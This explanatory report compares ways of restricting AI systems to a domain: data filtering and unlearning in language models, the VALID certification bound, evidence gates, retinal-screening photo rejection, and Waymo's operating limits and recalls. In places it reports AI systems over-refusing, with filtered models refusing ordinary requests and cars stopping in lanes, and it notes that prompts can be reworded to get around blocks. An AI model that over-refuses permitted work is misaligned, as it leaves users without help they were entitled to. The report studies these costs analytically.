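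In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They targeted this knowledge because it is dangerous, not because models are unreliable at it, but the same procedure works for other subjects. They compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents and dropped any training document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage of training, which reduced the share dropped from that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without filtering.

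Testing what a model doesn't know is surprisingly hard. On the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always picking the longest option gets 46% of the answers right. They therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance in that format, though they did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues warn, however, that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

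The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. The team had another AI model write 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when they had the abstract. Casper's 2023 post listed resistance to learning from the prompt as a goal of scoping but made an exception for simply retrieving an answer, and these questions required little more than that.

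Lacking a capability is an advantage when the capability would be unreliable. For example, a hospital could use a model that has no knowledge of drug doses and give it the current dosing guide to read.

Without the guide, such a model might still answer. A filtered model that scores at chance on a multiple-choice test has full coverage and a very high selective risk. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw the same problem in open-ended answers. They removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and produced nonsense on ordinary health questions. In one reply, a model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A developer worried about bad medical advice would make the advice worse by filtering alone.

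Rathi and Radford got the strongest effect by hiding individual tokens instead of dropping whole documents. Hiding tokens also keeps the rest of a page that mentions a disease in passing. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing power to become as good at predicting medical text as a token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match a document-filtered one. Token filtering slightly reduced performance in biology and had no effect on subjects further from medicine.

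Partial filtering can weaken a skill without removing it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model of 7 billion weights on data with 3% of the usual amount of text about Rust, a programming language. The model still wrote Rust, but only 18% of its attempts at short functions compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model.

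Their chess experiments help explain why some skill survives. They trained models only on games in which neither king was ever in check, then tested them on positions with a check. These models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. Training on positions without a check had evidently taught the filtered models much of what makes a good reply to one.

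If the aim is to prevent bad answers, filtering has to be combined with refusal training. This could be difficult, because a model may need to know something about medicine to recognize a medical question. Similarly, earlier studies found that models that had seen less toxic language in training were harder to teach to respond to it properly.

The results were different for medicine, where Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer others. The model trained with hidden tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suggest that hiding tokens makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish text that resembles its training data from text that doesn't.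 This is similar to learned abstention, since unfamiliarity is also a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them answer questions about one and refuse the other.

Unlearning removes a subject from a finished model, so developers don't have to train a new one. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the ability to selectively forget or suppress specific types of knowledge. One common method trains the model until its internal activity on the unwanted subject points in a random direction, while keeping its activity on other text unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breakers to suppress the biology knowledge and found that these also kept the model from using an abstract that contained the answer, which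 would be a serious loss for the hospital.

Removed abilities can return with further training. *DETER* (2026) describes an attempt to make this harder by adding a training signal that pushes against medical knowledge during pretraining, but the medical ability still came back.

### Domain certification

Tests of a scoped model cover only the prompts tried. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical bound that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

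Let L(y|x) be the probability that a model gives the answer y to the prompt x. An atomic certificate for y is an upper bound ε on this probability that holds for every prompt x. A domain certificate is a single ε that bounds the probability of every answer in a set F of forbidden answers. F doesn't have to contain every off-topic answer. The owner of a medical chatbot would include instructions for tax fraud but could leave out meaningless strings of words, because they are harmless and people have little reason to request them.

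An ordinary language model has no useful certificate, because a user can ask it to repeat almost any sentence. Emde and colleagues' algorithm, VALID, therefore adds a guide, a small model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It works as follows:

1. The general model samples an answer y to the prompt x. Let N be the answer's length in tokens.
2. The system computes two probabilities for that answer: L(y|x) from the general model, and G(y) from the guide, which does not see the prompt.
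3. If log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)) ≤ kN, the system releases the answer. The deployer chooses the threshold k.
4. Otherwise the system discards the answer and samples another. After T rejected answers it declines.

The allowance kN grows with the length of the answer because the gap between the two models tends to widen with every token.

The bound follows from the release rule. Raising 2 to the power of each side of the inequality in step 3 gives

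L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y).

If an answer breaks this condition for a given prompt, VALID never releases it, so its probability is 0. If the answer meets the condition, the chance of sampling it in any one round is L(y|x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). The system runs at most T rounds. Adding up the rounds gives the probability M(y|x) that VALID returns the answer:

M(y|x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt x, so no prompt can push the probability above this limit. People got around Google's block on two liver-related searches by rewording them, but rewording a question cannot change the guide's score for a given answer.

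Emde and colleagues illustrate the comparison with two imaginary answers, to which this example adds a length and a threshold. Suppose both answers are ten tokens long and the general model gives each token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic answer and 0.01 in the off-topic one. Let k be 2, so the general model's probability may exceed the guide's by a factor of up to 4 per token. The on-topic answer passes because its factor is 2, while the off-topic answer fails because its factor is 10.

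With one attempt (T = 1), the bound for the off-topic answer is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. Allowing five attempts raises it to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If an attacker's prompt makes the general model very likely to produce the off-topic answer, it also raises the ratio, so the system rejects the answer. The system releases the answer only if the prompt makes it unlikely, with an average probability of at most 0.04 per token in this example. The attacker would then have to wait for the model to produce it by chance.

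However, the certificate limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately, not the probability that the model gives any forbidden answer. If the bound for each off-topic answer is 10⁻¹⁴, the probabilities of a hundred trillion such answers could in theory add up to 1, and there are vastly more possible strings of ten tokens than that. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that the total is impractical to calculate, and instead use the worst case in a finite sample of off-topic answers.

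The same gap affects their advice on choosing ε. For a system that handles ten requests per second, or about 315 million a year, and whose owner can tolerate one forbidden answer a year, they recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That would be strict enough for any single forbidden answer, but for a list of 1,000, the guarantee would allow up to about 300 a year in total, although the real number would probably be far lower.

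### The cost in refused answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical test, they paired Llama-3-8B, a general model with 8 billion weights, with a guide that has 184 million. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research. The off-topic answers came from a general reading-comprehension dataset with its medical categories removed.

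The guide was good at recognizing the subject. At the threshold that best separated the two groups, the system rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of legitimate ones. A strong certificate requires a stricter threshold, and guaranteeing an ε of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in the sample meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. Most of these rejections were therefore needed for the certificate rather than to keep the model on topic in ordinary use.

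Short answers make certification harder. The guide's probability for an answer is a product with one factor per token, so an off-topic answer of one or two words can still get a fairly high score. The worst case in the sample sets the threshold for all the others. When the threshold rejected 10% of legitimate answers, 95% of the off-topic answers in all three domains had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

The researchers also measured the effect on the PubMedQA benchmark, counting a question as correct only if the general model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The model scored 73.4% without a certificate, 66.7% with an ε of 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with an ε of 10⁻¹⁰.

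Allowing more attempts can recover some of the lost coverage. If half of the general model's answers to a question fail the test, the system declines that question half the time with one attempt and about 3% of the time with five. Allowing five attempts makes the bound only five times weaker. The main drawback is the extra computing time, though in this case the system would need fewer than two attempts on average.

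A simpler design would use the guide alone, since it has never learned anything off-topic. But the guide is a much weaker model, and it answered medical questions far worse than the combined system.

### Wrong answers on the right subject

By the definitions used here, VALID is capability exclusion, even though it samples an answer, scores it and may decline, as an abstaining system does. The score measures how closely the answer resembles text from the domain, not how likely it is to be right. A false statement about a drug can look as much like medical text as a true one. Emde and colleagues note that a small guide may be unable to distinguish two similar sentences with opposite meanings.

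The PubMedQA results show how little this may protect against errors. Without VALID, the general model got 26.6% of the questions wrong. At an ε of 10⁻⁵, VALID accepted the reference answers to about 91% of the questions that the model got right. If it also released 91% of the wrong answers, coverage would fall to 91% while selective risk stayed at 26.6%. The benchmark doesn't test this, because it applies VALID to the reference answer rather than the model's own answer. Statistical guarantees about error rates require other methods.

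The guide can also misjudge an answer's subject because it has no access to the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a reasonable reply from a tax chatbot to someone asking when a report is due, but bad advice for someone asking how often to shower. The guide gives it the same score in both cases. The researchers suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, which would give the guide more information about the subject.

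### Gates that demand evidence

Another kind of gate checks whether an answer has support. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, calculates a support deficit from three numbers between 0 and 1:

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3.

A measures agreement among three sampled answers. P measures how similar the answer stays when the system rephrases the question. C is the fraction of the answer's content words that come from the documents in the prompt. The gate withholds the answer if S is above 0.55.

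Hintsanen tested the gate on 50 questions with three older OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o). Ten questions were answerable from the documents. In the other 40, the documents lacked the answer or contradicted each other, so the right response was to decline. Some of these prompts also pressed the model to answer confidently.

The gate raised overall accuracy from 50–70% to 76–82%, counting correct refusals as right answers. It blocked no answers to the ten answerable questions. It was weak when documents contradicted each other, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini still answered seven of those ten questions. Each time, the model chose one document's version and gave it consistently. An answer with A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these failures, has a deficit of about 0.54 and barely passes. The gate measures whether the model is consistent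 and whether its words appear in a document, so an answer taken from the wrong document can pass both checks.

Simply instructing the models to decline when the evidence was insufficient worked better than the gate, with 98% accuracy for the two newer models and 94% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding the gate to the instruction raised GPT-3.5-turbo to 96%, a difference of one question, and did not improve the others. However, the instruction made each newer model refuse one of the ten answerable questions, and the combined system refused the same questions.

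The gate was more useful when a model followed instructions poorly. In a second test, Hintsanen asked 100 questions without documents and counted every answer as a failure, even if it was true. GPT-3.5-turbo declined only 62 of the questions when told to, but the gate withheld all 100 of its answers. It withheld 98 and 99 answers from the other two models. Without documents, C is 0, so an answer can pass only if A and P add up to at least 1.35. In practice, the gate worked much like an exclusion on these questions, because it blocked almost every answer the models gave from memory, presumably including correct ones.

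Adding documents to the prompt restores coverage, but matching words is a weak test of whether a document supports an answer. "Safe during pregnancy" and "not safe during pregnancy" share nearly all their words, so the gate could release either answer based on the same leaflet. Hintsanen describes the word count as a stand-in for attribution, not a test of whether the document implies the answer. A developer could use a second language model to check this, but that model would also make mistakes and need a confidence threshold.

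## Eye-screening software that rejects unreadable photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It can cause blindness, which early treatment often prevents. Screening software checks photographs of the retina for the disease, so that a clinic without an eye doctor can decide who needs to see one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first such product, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The product combines exclusion with a simple form of abstention. Its approved indications exclude whole groups of patients, and a quality check rejects individual photographs that are unreadable. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, a 2026 review, lists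 the product under its current name, LumineticsCore, as one of three systems with FDA clearance.

### Patients and cameras outside the approved use

The FDA's summary of its decision, available in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the software to one camera, the Topcon NW400, and to adults with diabetes who have never had a diagnosis of retinopathy. The FDA's announcement, which Drug Discovery and Development reprinted, also excludes people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye, who have blurred vision, floaters or persistent vision loss, or who have any of several known retinal diseases.

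Most of these people need an eye doctor whatever the software would report, so the exclusion does them little harm. Pregnant patients, however, may have clear photographs that the software grades correctly. But a negative result comes with advice to return in 12 months, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018), and retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy. The software receives only four photographs, so its confidence in the diagnosis could not reveal this problem, and clinic staff have to ask patients whether they are pregnant.

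The label also excludes every other eye disease. In the trial that led to the authorization, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software gave six of them a negative result. That result covered only retinopathy, but a patient could easily take it to mean their eyes were healthy.

### The 2018 trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on 900 people at ten US primary care sites. The software's maker funded the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and held the results until the end. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes operated the cameras after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider images and scans of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these images and scans to provide the correct answers.

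IDx-DR's quality check is separate from the algorithm that looks for disease. The check assesses focus, colour balance and exposure, and whether the photographs show the right part of the retina. It responds within seconds, so the operator can try again. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more. If those also fail, the patient leaves without a result.

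Rejecting unreadable photographs is narrower than full learned abstention. The software checks whether a photograph is readable, not whether its diagnosis would be right, so it always gives an answer for a clear photograph, even when the case is borderline.

The trial produced the following results for the 852 patients with an expert grading.

| Software's result | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
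|---|---|---|
| Refer to an eye doctor | 173 | 65 |
| Negative | 25 | 556 |
| No result | 10 | 23 |

Among patients who got a result, the software detected 87.4% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 89.5% of those without it (its specificity). The headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, reflect statistical adjustments, including a correction for recruiting extra high-risk patients. The targets were 85% and 82.5%. In selective prediction terms, coverage was 96.1% and selective risk was 11%.

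Whether the last row of the table is safe depends on what happens to those 33 people. According to the FDA's summary, clinics should retest or refer them immediately, because they may have sight-threatening disease. If all 33 saw an eye doctor, the screening would find 183 of the 208 people with the disease, or 88%. If the clinics sent them home, it would find 83%, below the target.

An almost identical version of the software had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference examination, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and partly to differences in quality between photographs taken by clinic staff and those taken by professional photographers. The quality check evidently did not ensure that clinic photographs were as good as laboratory ones.

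### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in its clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to an ophthalmologist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that results for apparently normal eyes typically took one to two weeks to come back. Google had built screening software that was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

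Google's researchers observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The software rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a set quality. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Slow internet connections also caused delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

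Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Some nurses believed that the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes and that the trips were unnecessary. They sometimes lost time retaking or editing the images.

Rejections on this scale could also overwhelm the specialists. Thailand aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, or about 2.7 million. If the software rejected the photographs of a fifth of them, 540,000 people would need another examination, which is 2,700 for every retinal specialist in the country.

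During the study, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral, as the lead researcher explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020). This spared some patients a trip, but it brought back the remote reading that the software was supposed to replace.

In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national programme, with specialists checking every image. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening retinopathy. Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in that study. This wide range suggests that local conditions mattered a great deal.

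### Unreadable or merely unfamiliar

Some photographs are unreadable to anyone because a cataract clouds the lens or a small pupil lets in too little light. Others are readable to an eye doctor but darker or blurrier than the images the software learned from. Eye drops, better lighting or a second attempt can help with the first kind. For the second, the developer can train the software on ordinary clinic images or relax the quality threshold. The two kinds aren't sharply distinct, because clinicians also differ over which images they can grade, as Beede notes.

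Comparing the software with experts on the same photographs gives a rough estimate of how many rejections were avoidable. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, made this comparison for 4,537 photographs from 45 sites that used Google's system between 2019 and 2023. The software rejected 947 photographs, while ophthalmologists found 596 unreadable, so at least 351 of the rejections (37%) were photographs that a doctor could read. Google had set the rejection threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnoses, but Brant and colleagues write that each institution could in principle choose its own.

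*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports different results from a German diabetes hospital. The software rejected the photographs of 228 of the 875 patients tested. The study's percentages imply that ophthalmologists could read only about 40 of those 228 sets, so a more tolerant quality check would have helped few people.

A quality check can also pass a clear photograph of a kind the software has not learned to grade. Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, describe an Australian trial of software trained on images of Chinese patients. It gave more false alarms for Aboriginal patients than for others. Measuring focus and exposure would not detect such a mismatch. The FDA avoids another possible mismatch by restricting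 IDx-DR to one camera, so the software doesn't have to recognize photographs from unfamiliar equipment.

### Rejection rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent publications don't show rejection rates falling steadily since the Thai field study. Google's system rejected 20.9% of the photographs in India, about the same share as in Thailand. Tran and colleagues found rates from 3% to 24% in several studies of deployed systems. They also found a study in which the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

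EyeArt, another FDA-cleared product, did far better. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that it could grade all but four of 1,996 photographs taken without eye drops in the Retisalud screening programme.

Clinic procedure probably explains much of the variation. In the German study, IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 26.1% of patients, and staff could not get a full set from another 10.5%. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% in the US trial. The German study allowed no eye drops and no retakes after a rejection, and it included patients outside the US indications, such as people with previous laser treatment. In the US trial, 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, close to the 63.4% in the German study. The two groups of patients differed too much for an exact comparison, but retakes and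 eye drops clearly contributed much of the higher US coverage.

Practice also affects photograph quality. One medical student in the German study produced unusable photographs for 46.9% of patients on the first day and for none on the fourth. After a 196-day break, the share was 18.8%.

A low rejection rate can mean that the software is grading photographs it should reject. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), software at an Indian community health centre accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes. Human graders had found 50 of the 686 unreadable, 21 of them with cataracts, but the software graded 46 of those 50. Developers can lower the rejection rate by weakening the check, so the rate means little without a count of the unreadable photographs that got through.

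### What rejection costs the patient

Screening software most often rejects photographs of people who are older or already have eye disease. In India, it rejected photographs from 32.5% of patients over 60 and 14.9% of younger ones. In Germany, patients with rejected photographs were 61 years old on average, compared with 46 for those who received a result. Staff there failed to get a full set of photographs from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Accuracy among accepted patients is therefore a poor measure of how well a screening programme serves the people most at risk.

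Estimates of how many rejected patients have a serious disease vary widely. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* (Bonilla-Escobar, Eibel and colleagues, 2024) examined a programme in which doctors read the photographs. Of the patients with unreadable images who later had an eye examination, 64% had a sight-threatening condition. That figure includes conditions other than retinopathy, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to have the examination.

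*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* (2018), a study of a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, found much less disease. Among 799 patients with unreadable images who had a full examination within a year, 0.6% had severe retinopathy, 2.6% had the most advanced form and 2.9% had swelling in the central retina. In *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* (2012), 61.6% of people with unreadable first photographs had no retinopathy at their next screening, 10% had some, and the rest had unreadable photographs again.

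These differences change the case for referring every rejected patient. In the IDx-DR trial, this would have meant 23 unnecessary visits to find ten people with the disease, or about two per case. If only 6% had a sight-threatening disease, as the study of American Indians and Alaska Natives suggests, there would be about 15 unnecessary visits per case. Even that may be reasonable, since Brant and colleagues note that half of untreated eyes with severe advanced retinopathy go blind within five years. Referral is harder to justify when a doctor could have read the photograph and spared the patient the trip.

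A referral also protects only the patients who go. The Pittsburgh figures imply that about 22% of unreadable examinations were followed by a visit to an eye doctor within six months, compared with 42% of those that showed sight-threatening retinopathy. At the lower rate, referring the ten people with undetected disease in the IDx-DR trial would have found about two of them. Retinal Physician cites a randomized trial in young people with diabetes in which everyone offered AI screening at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those given an ordinary referral. When the software rejects a photograph, the patient loses the advantage of completing the examination at the clinic and has to rely on a referral.

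Retaking the photograph or using eye drops during the same visit is therefore well worth the small amount of staff time it takes. Having a specialist read rejected photographs while patients wait could also help, but only if enough specialists are available when several clinics need them at once. Operators of driverless taxis face the same problem when many cars request help together.

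## Driverless taxis: operating limits and calls for help

A driverless taxi that stops because its software is uncertain how to proceed is often in a traffic lane with vehicles behind it, whereas when eye-screening software rejects a photograph, the patient can wait in the clinic. Taxi operators try to prevent such stops by limiting where and when the cars drive, and they employ remote staff who can help when the software is uncertain. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2025 and 2026, some of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes and flood water, and others blocked the road by stopping.

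### Limits on a map and limits on the road

An operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a developer has designed an automated vehicle to work. It can cover place, weather, road type, speed and time of day, and can require certain features, such as a barrier between the two directions of traffic. In 2018, for example, Waymo received a permit to test cars in California with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the cars could drive day and night within a marked area, on city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph. Waymo had equipped them for fog and light rain.

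Software can check some of these conditions almost exactly. CBS News reports that until November 21, 2025, Waymo's permitted area in Northern California was the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose. Software can compare the car's position with such a boundary. A route planner can also leave out every road that the map classes as a freeway, so the car never has to recognize one. The car would break these limits only if the map or its recorded position were wrong.

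The car has to perceive other conditions. No map shows that a water main burst ten minutes ago, and a flooded street can look much the same whether the water is ten centimetres deep or fifty. A lane closure may be marked by a few cones and a sign hidden behind a truck. Limits that depend on perceiving such conditions are prone to both leakage and over-refusal, as are the filters that block excluded requests to a chatbot.

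A developer can avoid relying on the car's ability to perceive a hazard by excluding a broader set of situations that the software can identify exactly. If cars sometimes fail to notice closed freeway lanes, the company can keep them off freeways. If they misjudge flood water, it can suspend service when forecasters expect heavy rain. Waymo adopted both measures in 2026, although they also prevent many trips that the cars would have completed safely.

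### Leaving the operating domain

A car can also reach the edge of its operating domain during a trip. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways while the person in the driver's seat reads or watches a film. It does not apply in the United States, but it sets out clear steps for this situation. The system signals the driver to take over and keeps driving for at least ten seconds. If the driver does not respond, it carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally by switching on the hazard lights and slowing gently to a stop in its lane.

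The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised the limit to 130. At that speed a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, takes another 160 metres. The system therefore needs to identify the end of its domain about half a kilometre ahead. That is easy for the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but hard for standing water. For sudden obstacles, the regulation separately requires the system to be able to stop behind a blocked lane.

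A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so its software has to bring it to a safe stop or get help from remote staff. At Waymo, these workers respond to a car's requests for information and can suggest a path, but the software keeps driving. A request for help is a form of learned abstention if the software's uncertainty triggers it, while stopping at a map boundary is capability exclusion.

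### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars began driving into closed sections of freeway in the spring of 2026. The Washington Times (2026) describes one car driving past ramp closure signs into a construction zone near Phoenix on April 11, and five more doing so on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and issued a recall, which for a driverless fleet usually means a software update.

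Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that the cars may have either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. These problems need different fixes, because better recognition wouldn't help a car that had identified the closure and entered it anyway to avoid a truck.

A map could reduce the need for recognition when closures are planned. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the Phoenix construction zones as pre-planned, so a highway agency could in principle have sent Waymo their locations in advance. A map is less useful when workers don't place the cones where the plan shows them, or when the police close a road after a crash.

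Waymo installed new software in June, increased its use of remote assistance and gradually returned to freeways. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days.

The repair did not fix the problem. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. In another incident, a Waymo car pulled briefly onto the shoulder to pass highway patrol officers who were driving slowly across the lanes to hold back traffic. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes video of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

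California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. It applies to Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). He added that the incidents had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May 18 incident.

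Waymo also stopped offering freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply. It kept offering rides on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that none had caused a collision or an injury.

Later in November, Waymo filed two more recalls. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet, but one report cited in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871. One recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. Waymo had already fixed this problem with a software update. The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. On November 30, Waymo was still working on a fix, and its only remedy was to keep the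 cars off freeways.

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure helps in judging whether the cars should be on the road at all, but it is weak evidence of how well they handle closed lanes. Construction workers on foot depend on traffic staying out of those lanes, and a car can drive past them many times before it hits anyone. Keeping the cars off freeways was reasonable after a failed repair, especially since passengers can still make most trips on slower roads. The restriction could make trips less safe, however, because ordinary streets have more crossings, cyclists and pedestrians.

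The DMV will lift the restriction when Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Potter reports no timeline, and the DMV has not published a required success rate. Eleven incidents occurred in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, or about one every 3.6 days. If incidents happened independently at that rate, Waymo would need about 11 days of equally heavy freeway driving without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a 90% reduction would take about 110 such days.

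The real requirement would be higher, because the incidents were not independent. Three happened on the same day, and all the cars run much the same software, so one confusing closure can confuse several of them. The pause also limits Waymo to test cars with specialists on board, which presumably cover far fewer miles than the taxi service did. Test tracks and simulations can supply some of the missing evidence, but they include only the kinds of closure that engineers have thought to build.

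### Flood water

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down but kept driving. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

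The software had detected the danger, so a better flood detector alone would not have saved the car. It slowed the car instead of stopping it. Slowing down is sensible in many uncertain situations, such as when a pedestrian may step into the road, because it gives the car more time to react, but a slow car can still float away in deep water.

Waymo restricted its operations the same day and recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, so the fleet no longer depended entirely on each car's response to water. Waymo had not finished a permanent remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in May.

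Seven months later, a storm in San Francisco led to the opposite failure. On the morning of November 18, water spouting from manholes flooded two lanes of Oak Street. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. The woman who filmed it wrote that the car was stopped in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

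Treating the water as dangerous was reasonable, since firefighters rescued two people from cars stranded in flood water elsewhere in the city at about the same time. But a human driver who did not want to cross would probably have turned around or moved aside for others. The software kept the car out of the water but left it where it obstructed others.

Repeated stops also made the service nearly useless for passengers. One rider said he had spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between two neighbourhoods a few kilometres apart. The car had pulled over more than ten times when it came to flooded streets, and he could no longer reach the company's support staff. He guessed too many people were calling at once. Different workers may advise the cars, so his experience doesn't show that the cars were also waiting for help.

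Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that Waymo had tracked the storm for hours and taken some cars off the road beforehand. The company suspended its whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street. By then, the cars still on the road had to drive through the same flooded streets to reach a place to park.

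Waymo acted earlier for the next storm. On Sunday, November 22, it announced that it would stop Bay Area service at 4 a.m. the next day, the Monday before Thanksgiving. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited forecasts of severe storms, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. City officials had also asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

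This pause kept the cars off the road without requiring any car to judge the conditions itself. Because it relied on a forecast, it was broader than the danger. Forecasters expected some tidal flooding from Monday but the storm itself only on Tuesday, and San Francisco's mayor advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel. People who rely on Waymo had to find other transport for those trips.

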